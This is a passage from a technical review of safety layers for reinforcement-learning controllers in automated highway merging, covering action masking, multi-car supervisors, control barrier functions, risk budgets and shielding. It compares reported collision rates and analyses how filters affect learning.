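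The guarantee therefore covers only collisions that the ego vehicle causes. It also requires accurate measurements and other cars that stay within the assumed limits. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the limits are too wide, the predicted areas fill the road, and if they are too narrow, a real car can leave its predicted area and the proof no longer holds. They suggest comparing the limits with recorded movements.

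They did not test a ramp, where the fail-safe manoeuvre would have to change because the lane ends and cruise control cannot continue indefinitely. With the braking and reaction time of the first example, a car at 25 m/s needs 64.6 metres to stop. If the layer has not verified a gap by the time the car is that far from the end of the ramp, the car has to start braking.

Safety layers can also be slow. In this implementation, an average training step took 5.46 seconds with the safety layer and 0.112 seconds without it. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) states that exact set calculations are too slow for complex traffic and that faster methods often overestimate the risk.

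The same kind of check works for decisions that don't come from reinforcement learning. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to a large language model that proposes driving actions. The system checks the proposals in order until one passes, and computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel. The guarantee comes from the check, so it doesn't depend on how the language model arrived at its proposals.

### A supervisor for several cars

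When several automated cars approach a merge at once, whether an action is safe for one depends on what the others do. If six cars have five options each, there are 15,625 combinations of actions. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) avoid searching through them all by checking the cars one after another.

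A simple mask first removes impossible actions, such as moving into a lane that does not exist. A central supervisor then gives each automated car a priority:

$$p=p_m+p_d+p_h$$

The first term, $p_m$, is 0.5 for a car on the ramp and 0 for a car on the main road. The second, $p_d$, is the share of the ramp that the car has already covered. The third is $p_h=-\log(d/(1.2\,v))$, where $d$ is the distance to the car in front and $v$ is the speed. It is positive when the car follows by less than 1.2 seconds. (A tiny random number breaks ties.)

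Suppose a ramp car travelling at 25 m/s has covered 80 of 100 metres and is 30 metres, or exactly 1.2 seconds, behind another car. Its priority is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.3. A main-road car at the same speed with a 15-metre gap ahead has a priority of 0.69, so the supervisor checks the ramp car first. If the main-road car's gap were only 7.5 metres, its priority would be 1.39 and the supervisor would check it first.

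The supervisor predicts the next few steps for the car at the top of the list and its neighbours. It moves human-driven cars by the Intelligent Driver Model and by MOBIL, a standard model of lane changes. Automated cars further down the list repeat their last action in this prediction. If two trajectories come too close, the supervisor replaces the chosen action with the one that has the largest safety margin:

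$$a'=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{k}\;d_k(a)$$

Here $d_k(a)$ is the distance to the nearest relevant car at predicted step $k$ after action $a$. The supervisor fixes that car's trajectory and moves on to the next car, which has to avoid it.

Chen and colleagues tried different numbers of predicted steps. In their heaviest traffic, four to six automated and three to five human-driven cars approached a 100-metre merge lane at 25 to 27 m/s.

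| Predicted steps | Collision rate, medium traffic | Collision rate, heavy traffic | Mean speed, heavy traffic (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 7% | 16% | 21.7 |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 22.5 |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 22.6 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 22.6 |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 22.7 |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 23.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 3% | 22.5 |
| 12 | 0% | 5% | 21.3 |
| 14 | 1% | 5% | 21.8 |

With seven to nine steps there were no collisions, and the cars drove slightly faster than without a supervisor. Three steps are too few because the supervisor detects some conflicts too late to avoid them. Chen and colleagues attribute the collisions at ten or more steps to the random variation of up to 5 per cent that they added to the human-driven cars' movements, which makes distant predictions less accurate.

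Each rate appears to come from 90 test episodes, 30 for each of three random seeds. With no collisions in 90 episodes, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. The improvement over no supervisor is too large to be chance. The rise in collisions with predictions longer than nine steps is less certain for any single row, but together the three longest predictions had about a dozen collisions in 270 episodes, while the three best settings had none.

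These results come without a proof. They depend on human drivers behaving almost exactly as the supervisor predicts, which they do here because the simulator uses the same two models. They also depend on a roadside station that sees every car and on automated cars that all follow its commands. Even then, the replacement is only the best action available, and its safety margin may be too small. If each predicted step lasts as long as a decision, 0.2 seconds, eight steps cover 1.6 seconds, while a car at 25 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs over four seconds to stop. An action can therefore pass this check and still make a crash unavoidable.

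The MOBIL driver model also doesn't take into account that the ramp ends, so simulated human drivers sometimes get held up there. Chen and colleagues noted this flaw and planned to use better driver models in later work.

### The same idea for a single car

In *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022) built a similar layer for one automated car among human-driven ones. With only one car to control, they needed no priorities or roadside station. The car starts in a randomly chosen position, either on the ramp or in one of several main-road lanes, and a version of soft actor-critic chooses among five actions.

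A *motion predictor* uses the two driver models from Chen and colleagues to predict how the surrounding cars will move, and checks whether the ego vehicle's trajectory comes too close to any of them. If it does, an *action substitution module* selects the action whose smallest predicted gap is largest. The gap is the distance to the nearest surrounding car for a lane change, and to the car in front for any other action.

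The tests had 30 episodes for each traffic level:

| Predicted steps | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives the 17 per cent as the result for heavy traffic.) Thirty episodes are too few to judge one traffic level. But across all three levels, there were about eight collisions in 90 episodes without the layer and none in 90 with seven steps, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

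Collision rates need to be read together with speed. In heavy traffic, a PPO policy without any safety layer also had no collisions, but it averaged only 11 m/s. The protected soft actor-critic policy averaged 25 m/s with seven predicted steps.

This layer has no proof either, and its results also depend on simulated drivers behaving as predicted. Liu and colleagues planned to train it with data from real drivers and test it in real traffic. If a driver on the main road sped up to keep the ego vehicle out and the driver model had not predicted this, the predictor could allow a merge that ended in a collision. Set-based prediction would include that acceleration if it stayed within the assumed limits.

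### A budget for risk

Fixed distances may be too short in dense traffic and needlessly long on an empty road. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the limit vary. Each action has a cost that rises as the ego vehicle gets too close to other cars, and each episode has a total budget for these costs. At every step, the highest cost the layer accepts is

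$$\tau=\frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{remaining steps}}\times g$$

The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes suddenly. If the chosen action's cost exceeds $\tau$, the layer replaces it with the action with the lowest predicted risk.

On the merging task in highway-env, the layer reduced a deep Q-network's average collision rate across four kinds of traffic from 11.2 to 1.2 per cent. The network was the same in both tests, so the layer must account for the improvement.

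Tomashevskiy proves that every action stays within the cost limit if an acceptable replacement always exists, but the cost is only a proxy for danger. Some collisions remained, so acceptable replacements were sometimes missing, the cost did not capture every danger, or both.

The budget can tighten the limit only after an action has exceeded it, although Tomashevskiy intends the limit to tighten as the budget runs down. Suppose the budget is 10 for 100 steps, so that the first limit is 0.1 when $g$ is 1. An action that uses exactly 0.1 leaves 9.9 for 99 steps, so the limit stays at 0.1. An action that uses less raises the limit. The theorem's assumption rules out actions that exceed the limit, so while that assumption holds, only the traffic factor $g$ can make the layer stricter.

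### Eleven networks behind a gate

Yan and colleagues' system relies on the safe following distance. It checks the gaps to four cars, those ahead and behind in the ego vehicle's lane and those ahead and behind in the next one. A table then lists the permitted actions:

- If the gap ahead is unsafe, the car may not go faster or keep its speed.
- If the gap behind is unsafe, it may not slow down.
- It may change lane only if both gaps in the next lane are safe.
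- If these rules leave no action, the table permits keeping speed.

The last rule is a default with no safety argument to support it. In the example at 25 m/s, a car following too closely would rule out braking. If the next lane were also full, the ego vehicle would keep its speed and continue to close in on the leader.

If the table forbids the main network's choice, a gate passes control to a backup network that cannot choose that action. If the backup's choice is also forbidden, another backup chooses between the two remaining actions.

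A simpler method needs only one network. It checks the actions in order of Q-value, highest first, and takes the first that passes the safety check. Yan and colleagues ran 1,000 merging episodes with each of the two methods, with a plain network, and with a network paired with a rule-based driver that overrides its unsafe actions. They repeated the tests in *adversarial* traffic, where cars in the next lane may suddenly force their way into the ego vehicle's lane.

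| Method | Collision-free, normal | Merged, normal | Collision-free, adversarial | Merged, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 73.7% |
| Rule-based override | 48.2% | 89.3% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| Simple action check | 100% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| Eleven networks with gate | 100% | 89.8% | 95.4% | 94.2% |

In normal traffic, the plain network failed to complete the merge in 407 episodes and collided in 27. Both safety checks eliminated the collisions and raised the success rate by more than 25 percentage points. Some methods had more successful merges than collision-free episodes, so an episode with a collision can evidently still count as a successful merge.

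The ten additional networks made little difference in normal traffic. The gated system completed 28 more merges in 1,000 than the simple check, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Its advantage was clearer in adversarial traffic, where it had 46 collisions and the simple check had 103. It also merged slightly less often there, so more cautious driving may explain some of the advantage.

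The conditions were much easier than on a real freeway. The surrounding cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s, about 22 mph. Yan and colleagues also took all positions and speeds directly from the simulator, so they did not test the gate with sensor errors or hidden cars.

Low speeds also make the required gaps short. With the paper's braking limit of 6 m/s² and reaction time of 0.125 seconds, a car at 10 m/s behind one at 5 m/s needs a gap of 7.5 metres. The paper appears to measure the gap between the centres of the cars, which are 5 metres long. If the code does the same, only 2.5 metres remain between the bumpers.

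The gate's protection depends on other cars staying in their lanes, braking no harder than assumed and being exactly where the data shows them. Adversarial traffic breaks the first assumption. On a multi-lane highway, the gated system had no collisions in normal traffic, but it collided in 13.4 per cent of adversarial episodes. A car that forces its way in can make a safe gap unsafe within a single step, after the gate has approved the action. To allow for this, the gate would have to assume that any car in the next lane might move over, and it would then approve fewer merges.

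## How can a safety layer correct acceleration and steering?

A policy that outputs a continuous acceleration might output +1 m/s² when only braking is safe. The safety layer then has to calculate how much acceleration it can allow and change the output to fit. In other designs, the network chooses a goal instead of an acceleration, such as giving way to a particular car, and a planner works out how to achieve it.

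### The nearest allowed acceleration

A *control barrier function*, written $h$, measures how far the car is from danger. It is non-negative in safe states, and the layer allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly $h$ may fall. While $h$ is large, the car may approach the danger fast. As $h$ approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, so a car that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition stays in safe states.

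If the policy requests an acceleration $u_{\text{RL}}$, the layer finds the nearest acceleration $u$ that meets the condition and that the car can achieve:

$$\min_u\,(u-u_{\text{RL}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{dh}{dt}+\alpha h\ge0,\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}$$

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a leader at 20 m/s. Let $h$ be the gap minus 2 metres minus the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second, so $h=30-2-25=3$ metres. The gap shrinks by 5 metres every second, and each m/s² of acceleration lowers $h$ by another metre per second. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the condition is

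$$-5-u+3\ge0,\quad\text{or}\quad u\le-2$$

The safety layer therefore changes a request for +1 m/s² to −2 m/s² but leaves a request for −3 m/s² unchanged. With $\alpha=0.5$ the limit would be −3.5 m/s², and with $\alpha=2$ it would be +1 m/s², so the request for +1 m/s² would pass.

The layer repeats this calculation at every control step. If the leader holds its speed and the policy still outputs an acceleration above the limit, the ego vehicle's braking peaks at about 2.15 m/s² and then eases off. After two seconds the ego vehicle is driving at 21.5 m/s with a gap of 23.9 metres, and it eventually settles at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 metres. If the leader then braked at 6 m/s², the limit would tighten as the speed difference grew. The ego vehicle would brake at up to almost 6 m/s² and stop 2 metres behind the leader.

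But if the ego vehicle closes in on a much slower car, the limit can require harder braking than the ego vehicle can achieve, and the optimisation then has no solution.

### Allowing for uncertain movement

The calculation above assumes an exact model of how both cars move. Udatha, Lyu and Dolan (2022) dropped this assumption in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* by adding a random error to each car's velocity. They required the barrier condition to hold with a probability of 99 per cent.

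Their $h$ is the squared distance between the two cars minus the square of a safe distance of 8 metres. If the ego vehicle is $d$ metres behind the other car and approaches it at a speed $c$, their condition amounts to

$$c+u\,\Delta t\le\frac{\alpha(d^2-64)}{2d}-2.33\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in the relative velocity, and its average is taken as zero. The factor 2.33 comes from the 99 per cent requirement. With their $\alpha$ of 0.75 and no uncertainty, the ego vehicle may approach at up to 1.35 m/s from a distance of 10 metres. If $\sigma$ were 0.5 m/s, the limit would fall to 0.19 m/s. (The constraint printed in the paper has only half this uncertainty margin, which would give a probability of about 88 per cent instead of 99. It may be a misprint.)

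The acceleration has little effect in this formula because the time step $\Delta t$ is 0.01 seconds. Even braking at 6 m/s² changes the left side by only 0.06 m/s. The condition therefore hardly restricts the acceleration until the approach speed reaches its limit, and then it requires more braking than a car can deliver. This may be why the policy in the published plots switches to full braking near the 8-metre distance and back towards full throttle when the distance grows.

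The 99 per cent requirement also applies to each step separately. If errors in successive steps were independent, the condition would hold for a full second only 37 per cent of the time, although a brief violation would not necessarily bring the cars closer than 8 metres.

Udatha and colleagues built the barrier function's limits into training, so that each update has to keep the policy's average action within them. Solving the nearest-action problem at every step of the drive, as a second optimisation alongside the learning, would have taken too much computing. As described, the algorithm doesn't correct individual actions after training, so if the network outputs an unsafe acceleration, the car carries it out. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the safe distance outside the conditions seen in training.

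The researchers tested the policy in CARLA on a curved ramp with one car on the main road, which did not react to the ego vehicle. The policy controlled only the throttle and brake, while an ordinary controller steered. In the plotted runs, with the other car at 20, 30 or 40 km/h, the ego vehicle stayed at least 8 metres from it. When the researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0.75 to 15 in the 20 km/h case, the ego vehicle accelerated from the start and merged ahead of the other car instead of waiting and merging behind it. The higher value permits an approach speed of 27 m/s at a distance of 10 metres, so the barrier restricts the ego vehicle only when it is almost at the safe distance.

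For a second test, Udatha and colleagues extracted about 100,000 data points on one-on-one merges from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. They rewarded the policy for following the recorded driver's path. In their examples, the ego vehicle left that path to keep its distance from the other car, which repeated its recorded movements. The plots show that the method can work, but the paper gives no collision rates or comparison with other methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Safe Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (Udatha, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) added tests on two more sets of recordings, US-101 and exiD, and ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes.

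### Capping the speed

Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, calculated the limit from the safe following distance instead of a barrier function. At each step of 0.1 seconds, the ego vehicle may choose any next speed $v'$ from which it could still stop behind the leader:

$$g\ge\frac{v+v'}{2}\,r+\frac{v'^2}{2d_E}-\frac{v_l^2}{2d_L}+\varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is the gap, $v$ the ego vehicle's current speed, $v_l$ the leader's speed and $r$ the reaction time. The ego vehicle and the leader can brake at $d_E$ and $d_L$ respectively, and $\varepsilon$ is the gap that must remain after both have stopped, typically 2 metres. The largest $v'$ that satisfies the condition caps the acceleration.

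In the example with a 30-metre gap, suppose both cars can brake at 6 m/s². The largest safe next speed under SECRM-2D is then 26.55 m/s, so it allows a requested acceleration of +1 m/s², which the barrier function changed to −2 m/s². The ego vehicle may hold 25 m/s until the gap shrinks to 23.25 metres. The two methods differ mainly because SECRM-2D assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, while the barrier function keeps a full second of travel in reserve.

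The barrier function replaces a forbidden acceleration with the nearest allowed one, while SECRM-2D rescales the network's output so that its whole range fits at or below the cap. If the car's acceleration normally ranges from −6 to 3 m/s² and the cap is −2 m/s², an output that would normally mean +1 m/s² becomes −2.89 m/s². With SECRM-2D, the car therefore brakes harder than the cap requires unless the network outputs its maximum.

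SECRM-2D applies the same kind of check to the gaps ahead of and behind the car in a new lane. If either gap is too short, the car stays in its current lane.

At a steady 25 m/s with equal brakes, these limits require a gap of only 4.5 metres. If the leader could in fact brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 6 m/s², the required gap would be 17.5 metres, and a car following at 4.5 metres would hit the leader in an emergency stop. Shi and colleagues state that SECRM-2D avoids crashes if it has accurate estimates of the surrounding cars' reaction times and braking rates. In a separate test of overtaking in tight traffic, assuming a reaction time of 1 second instead of 0.1 for every car lowered the average speed from 21.3 to 19.2 m/s.

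### Crash tests of earlier controllers

Shi and colleagues compared SECRM-2D with two learned controllers from 2020 and two rule-based drivers. Ye and colleagues' lane-changing policy learned from penalties for collisions and near misses. Cao and colleagues' highway-exit planner combines learning with tree search and traffic-rule constraints. One rule-based driver uses the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL. The other uses the Gipps model and drives at nearly the same maximum safe speed as SECRM-2D.

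The tests took place in SUMO, on a loop road and on a model of a freeway interchange near Toronto. In the emergency tests, the cars ahead suddenly braked. The ego vehicle could escape into another lane on the loop but not on the freeway. The table shows the share of tests that ended in a crash.

| Controller | Loop, normal | Loop, heavy traffic | Loop, emergency | Freeway, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
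| Learned lane changes | 3% | 7% | 21% | 24% |
| Learned exit planner | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 17% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gipps model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| SECRM-2D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned lane-changing policy crashed most often in every column, so penalties in its reward did not make it safe when traffic stopped suddenly. However, the freeway results are hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues do not explain why the Gipps model, which should also leave enough room to stop, crashed in 12 per cent of tests. The number of tests is also unclear. The loop results come from 30 random seeds, but 30 single runs cannot produce a rate of 21 per cent.

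In a merging test on the same interchange, SECRM-2D had no crashes but failed to merge in 13 per cent of attempts. It had trained on the freeway and its exit, not on the on-ramp. The published crash rates for the other four controllers range from 11 to 23 per cent, but these results are suspect. For three of the controllers, all the figures, including speed and jerk, are identical to those from an overtaking test. For the fourth, only the crash rate differs. Two different tests are unlikely to give identical results, so the merging comparison can't show how much safer SECRM-2D is than the others.

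### A network that chooses goals

The policies described so far output an acceleration directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who had argued in 2016 that an average reward cannot ensure safety, instead had the network in their double merge output a set of "desires": a target speed, a lateral position, and a label for every other car. The label specifies whether the planner should give way to that car, go ahead of it, or keep a distance from it.

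With six other cars there are 729 combinations of labels alone, so the network chooses in stages that each have only a few options. It decides whether to change lane, then whether to go, stay or "push" (aim for the line between the lanes), then whether to change speed, and finally how to label each car.

The planner turns these desires into penalties and looks for the path with the lowest total penalty over the next second, in steps of 0.1 seconds. For a car labelled "give way", the ego vehicle should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after that car. If it would arrive only 0.2 seconds later, the penalty is 0.3, and if it would arrive half a second later or more, the penalty is zero.

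Under its hard constraints, the planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same time, however low the path's cost. It therefore does not follow the network's instruction to go ahead of a car if every path that does so breaks a constraint. This protection depends on the predictions, which include only one path for each other car. As with Chen and colleagues' supervisor, the plan is also too short to rule out a later crash. It covers one second, but a car at 16 m/s, roughly the speed in the double-merge example, needs 2.7 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s².

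### A catalogue of safe manoeuvres

*High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) replaces the single prediction with a worst case. Its planner controls only the ego vehicle's acceleration. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner checks whether the ego vehicle can enter the *conflict zone*, where the two streams of traffic meet. It assumes that the nearest car approaching the zone accelerates at 4 m/s² until it reaches 15 m/s, and that the car beyond the zone brakes at 4 m/s² to a stop. The ego vehicle enters only if it can leave the zone half a second before the approaching car could arrive and can stop behind the car beyond the zone.

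Suppose the approaching car is 30 metres from the zone and travelling at 10 m/s. It would arrive in 3 seconds at constant speed, but in the worst case it takes 2.2 seconds. The ego vehicle must therefore be out of the zone within 1.7 seconds, which leaves a margin of 0.5 seconds. If it can't, the planner computes a fail-safe trajectory that stops before the zone. This trajectory should always be available as long as the ego vehicle hasn't entered the zone.

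The planner has the car enter whenever that is safe, so the network decides only how the car gives way. The car can keep up speed and brake late (progressive), slow down gently (defensive), or hold its speed for now (cooperative). Keeping up speed lets the ego vehicle enter sooner if the other driver is about to yield, which the network infers from the cars' recent movements. Giving the network 2.4 seconds of history instead of only the present moment reduced the average time from 15.9 to 14.1 seconds and made the ride more comfortable.

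The table gives results for traffic averaging 15 m/s, in which 30 or 70 per cent of drivers yielded. The discomfort score counts only jerk above 5 m/s³.

| How the car gave way | Time, 30% yield | Discomfort, 30% yield | Time, 70% yield | Discomfort, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always progressive | 11.4 s | 31.7 | 9.5 s | 28.9 |
| Always defensive | 14.4 s | 7.4 | 11.7 s | 3.7 |
| Fixed comfort setting | 14.1 s | 1.4 | 11.7 s | 2.2 |
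| Chosen at random | 11.2 s | 21.2 | 8.2 s | 19.9 |
| Chosen by the network | 13.2 s | 0.9 | 9.7 s | 1.1 |

None of the five methods, including the random one, had a collision, so the safety came from the planner and the learning improved only speed and comfort. The network had a larger advantage when more drivers yielded, saving two seconds over the fixed comfort setting and halving the discomfort.

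Each comparison used only 50 benchmark episodes, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the planner's calculation. But the simulated traffic could exceed the worst case the planner assumes. The driver model allowed braking at up to 10 m/s², and a car that brakes this hard from 15 m/s stops in 17 metres less than the planner expects. In the fastest traffic, about half of the drivers also had desired speeds above 15 m/s. No collisions occurred in the tests, but the planner's assumptions do not guarantee safety in this traffic.

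### Improving a complete trajectory

A planner can also start from the network's own trajectory. Like a policy gradient, an optimiser that makes small adjustments cannot turn a trajectory that enters behind another car into one that enters ahead of it. To choose between them, it would have to solve both cases and compare the results, and the number of cases grows with the number of cars.

*Lane-Merging Using Policy-based Reinforcement Learning and Post-Optimization* (Hart, Rychly and Knoll, 2020) leaves this choice to the network. A soft actor-critic policy controls the ego vehicle's steering and acceleration in a simulation of the coming seconds, in which the surrounding cars react. The optimiser then adjusts the resulting trajectory to minimise jerk, closeness to other cars or the road's edge, and distance from the original trajectory. Because it changes steering as well as acceleration,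 it can move the path sideways away from another car.

Before correction, the policy avoided causing a collision in 97.31 per cent of runs with three other cars and in 96.05 per cent of runs on a highway with five. Hart and colleagues report 1,000 runs per scenario, which cannot produce these exact percentages. A run counted as a success if it ended without such a collision, so these rates do not measure how often the car merged. After optimisation, they report that there were no collisions within the planned period and that jerk fell by more than 96 per cent.

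Despite these results, the optimiser does not guarantee safety. It penalises collisions heavily but has no hard constraint against them, and it may fail to find a solution. A separate collision check follows. Hart and colleagues suggest emergency braking if the optimiser fails, but they did not test this. The method also assumes that the other cars move as they did in the simulation. If the optimiser delays the ego vehicle's entry, a driver who had made room for the original trajectory may not do so for the new one.

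### A risk limit for each passenger

Li and colleagues limit the average safety cost and also check each action. They calculate the limit from the passenger's risk preference, between 0 and 100 per cent, and a number between 0.5 and 1 that represents traffic density.

The calculation uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. Nine rules link categories of passenger preference and traffic density to a small, medium or large limit. For example, a neutral passenger in light traffic gets a large limit, and a conservative one in heavy traffic gets a small limit. With a preference of 45 per cent and a density of 0.57, the rules give the small limit a strength of 0.25, the medium one 0.35 and the large one 0.65. Each limit category has a curve over the possible limits, from 0 to 0.1. The method cuts off each curve at its category's strength, combines the areas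 under the curves, and takes the centre of the combined area as the limit, which is 0.0595 in this example.

This number looks more precise than it is, because Li and colleagues chose the rules and curves by judgement and did not test whether passengers agreed with it. In their experiments, a limit of 0.01 gave the lowest cost and highest reward, and larger limits could make training unstable. Their formula for the spacing between cars also makes the gaps wider as the density number rises, so if the simulator follows this formula, their "high" density is the lightest traffic.

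Before the car carries out a manoeuvre that the network has chosen, the model predictive controller works out where it would take the car, and the shield compares the result with the predicted positions of the other cars. It makes three corrections:

- If a move to the left would cause a collision, the car slows down instead.
- If the car has already merged and the network chooses to move right, the car stays in its lane.
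- If the car would draw level with another car that blocks the target lane, it slows down instead of accelerating or holding its speed.

The shield does not check the replacement action, so it can make the car slow down when another vehicle is close behind. The accompanying proof that shielding improves safety assumes that each replacement has a lower cost than the original action, so it does not cover this case.

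Li and colleagues also prove that the weight on the safety cost converges close to its best value. The proof assumes that each policy update comes within a fixed error of the best policy for the current weight, but a convergence guarantee for the neural network would have to prove this assumption.

The researchers tested each policy in 400 episodes at each of three densities. The full system had a collision rate of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, or about five collisions in 1,200 episodes. A policy with the same risk limit but no shield had the same rates. But the shield reduced the average safety cost at high density from 0.23 to 0.02. This cost also counts predicted dangers and unnecessary moves to the right. The shield blocks some of these automatically, so part of the reduction follows directly from its design.

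### How do the results compare?

The traffic in these studies ranged from town speeds to freeway speeds. The table gives the results with each safety method in place.

| Study | Traffic speed | Collisions | Successful merges | Comfort | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udatha and colleagues (2022) | 6–11 m/s | No rate given | No rate given | Not measured | Not given |
| Shi and colleagues, ramp test | Up to 15 m/s | 0% | 87% | Mean jerk 1.21 m/s³ | Not given |
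| Kamran and colleagues | 8 or 15 m/s on average | 0% | No rate given | Lowest or near-lowest discomfort of five methods | Not given |
| Hart and colleagues | 4–6 m/s | 0% | No rate given | Jerk more than 96% lower | About 0.3 s per plan |
| Li and colleagues | 17–27 m/s at the start | 0.3–0.5% | 99.0–99.5% | Not measured | Not given |

Li and colleagues report the only collisions, but their traffic was the fastest, and they counted a test as a success only if the car reached the goal with a low safety cost. The studies with no collisions used slower traffic, and in Shi and colleagues' study the car often failed to merge. The figures therefore do not show which design is safest.

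Computing time matters more at higher speeds because the car travels farther before the calculation ends. Hart and colleagues' network needs 2.24 milliseconds per decision, or 112 milliseconds for a trajectory of 50 steps. The optimiser adds 206 milliseconds, according to earlier work with 40 steps. In the total of about 0.3 seconds, a car covers about 1.6 metres at the 5 m/s of their tests and 8 metres at 25 m/s. On a freeway, the planner would therefore have to start from the car's predicted position at the end of the calculation. A barrier function that corrects a single acceleration needs only a subtraction and a comparison.

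## What does a safety layer do to learning, and when does it fail?

When a car trains with a safety layer, it learns from the results of the corrected actions, which may differ from the ones its policy chose. The policy may therefore drive well only when the layer is active. The layer can also fail while the car is driving, for example when every available action breaks its rules.

### Which action goes into the record?

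Suppose a gap is closing in the toy merge, so merging now would certainly cause a collision and give a reward of −100. Waiting still gives a reward of −1 and has a value of 6.02. The policy selects merging, but the safety layer makes the car wait. The algorithm can store either the proposed merge or the executed wait with the reward of −1 and the next state.

If the learner stores the proposed action, the Q-value of merging moves towards 6.02, which is also the Q-value of waiting. This is correct while the safety layer is active, because the layer makes the car wait when the policy proposes a merge. But with equal Q-values, the policy doesn't learn to prefer waiting, and if someone switches the layer off, the car may merge and crash.

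If the algorithm stores the executed action, the record correctly describes what waiting does, but the algorithm gets no data on merging into a closing gap. A network may assign that merge the value of 7.8 that merging has in other states. The policy then keeps proposing the merge, and the targets for earlier states use 7.8 instead of 6.02. To prevent this, a designer can leave blocked actions out of the maximum in the target, or add a second record that penalizes the proposed merge.

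PPO must be trained on the proposed action, because its updates are designed for actions drawn from the policy itself. Suppose the policy proposes merging 90 per cent of the time and waiting 10 per cent, and the layer turns every merge into a wait. Both proposals have the same result, so the updates should cancel out on average. They don't cancel if waiting is stored as the action every time. Waiting then becomes more likely when PPO's estimate of the state's average value is slightly too low, because waiting looks better than average, and less likely when the estimate is too high.

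### Part of the environment or part of the policy?

Storing the proposed action treats the layer as part of the environment. If $\varphi(s,a)$ is the action that the car carries out when the policy proposes $a$, the policy faces an environment with

$$P_\varphi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\varphi(s,a)),\qquad r_\varphi(s,a)=r(s,\varphi(s,a))$$

Storing the executed action treats the layer as part of the policy, so the policy is the network followed by the layer and the environment is unchanged. Both views describe the same drives with the same rewards, so the best possible driving is the same. They differ in how the algorithm computes improvements.

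The difference matters most for *action projection*, which moves a proposed action to the closest safe one, as a control barrier function does. Suppose the highest safe acceleration is −2 m/s². Proposals of −1, 0 and +1 m/s² all become −2. If the layer is part of the environment, all three proposals have the same Q-value, so the policy's gradient is zero. If the layer is part of the policy, DDPG multiplies two slopes:

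$$\frac{dQ(s,\varphi(s,a))}{da}=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial a},\qquad u=\varphi(s,a)$$

Above the limit, a small change in the proposal does not change the executed action, so the second slope is zero. In this example, neither view produces a learning signal to brake. The rescaling that Shi and colleagues use in SECRM-2D avoids this problem. In the earlier example, with the same limit, each extra 1 m/s² in the proposal still adds 0.44 m/s² to the executed acceleration.

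The flat region does no harm if −2 m/s² is the best acceleration and the layer stays on. But if braking at 3 m/s² would give a higher reward, the policy may never learn to do so. Suppose it proposes +1 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Proposals below −2 m/s² are then more than six standard deviations from the mean and practically never occur.

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, store the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction. With their settings, the penalty per step is 0.065 when a proposal of +1 m/s² is corrected to −2 and 0.043 when the proposal is 0, so the policy learns to move towards the limit. The penalty need not make the best driving worse, because if the layer leaves safe actions unchanged, the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing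 the corrected action itself.

### A theorem about learning behind a filter

Designers often worry that a safety filter will prevent a policy from reaching its best performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that it need not. They treat the filter as part of the environment and assume the following, apart from technical conditions:

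- The rewards are bounded, and the rules of the environment don't change over time.
- Every training episode starts in a state from which the car can avoid failure forever.
- The filter is perfect. It replaces every action that could lead out of this set of states and never changes any other action.

Under these conditions, the car never fails during training, whatever the policy proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. And if the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together satisfy

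$$V^{\text{exec}}(s)\ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)-\varepsilon$$

Here $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest expected discounted reward of any policy that never fails. The filter allows all of these policies because it lets every safe action through.

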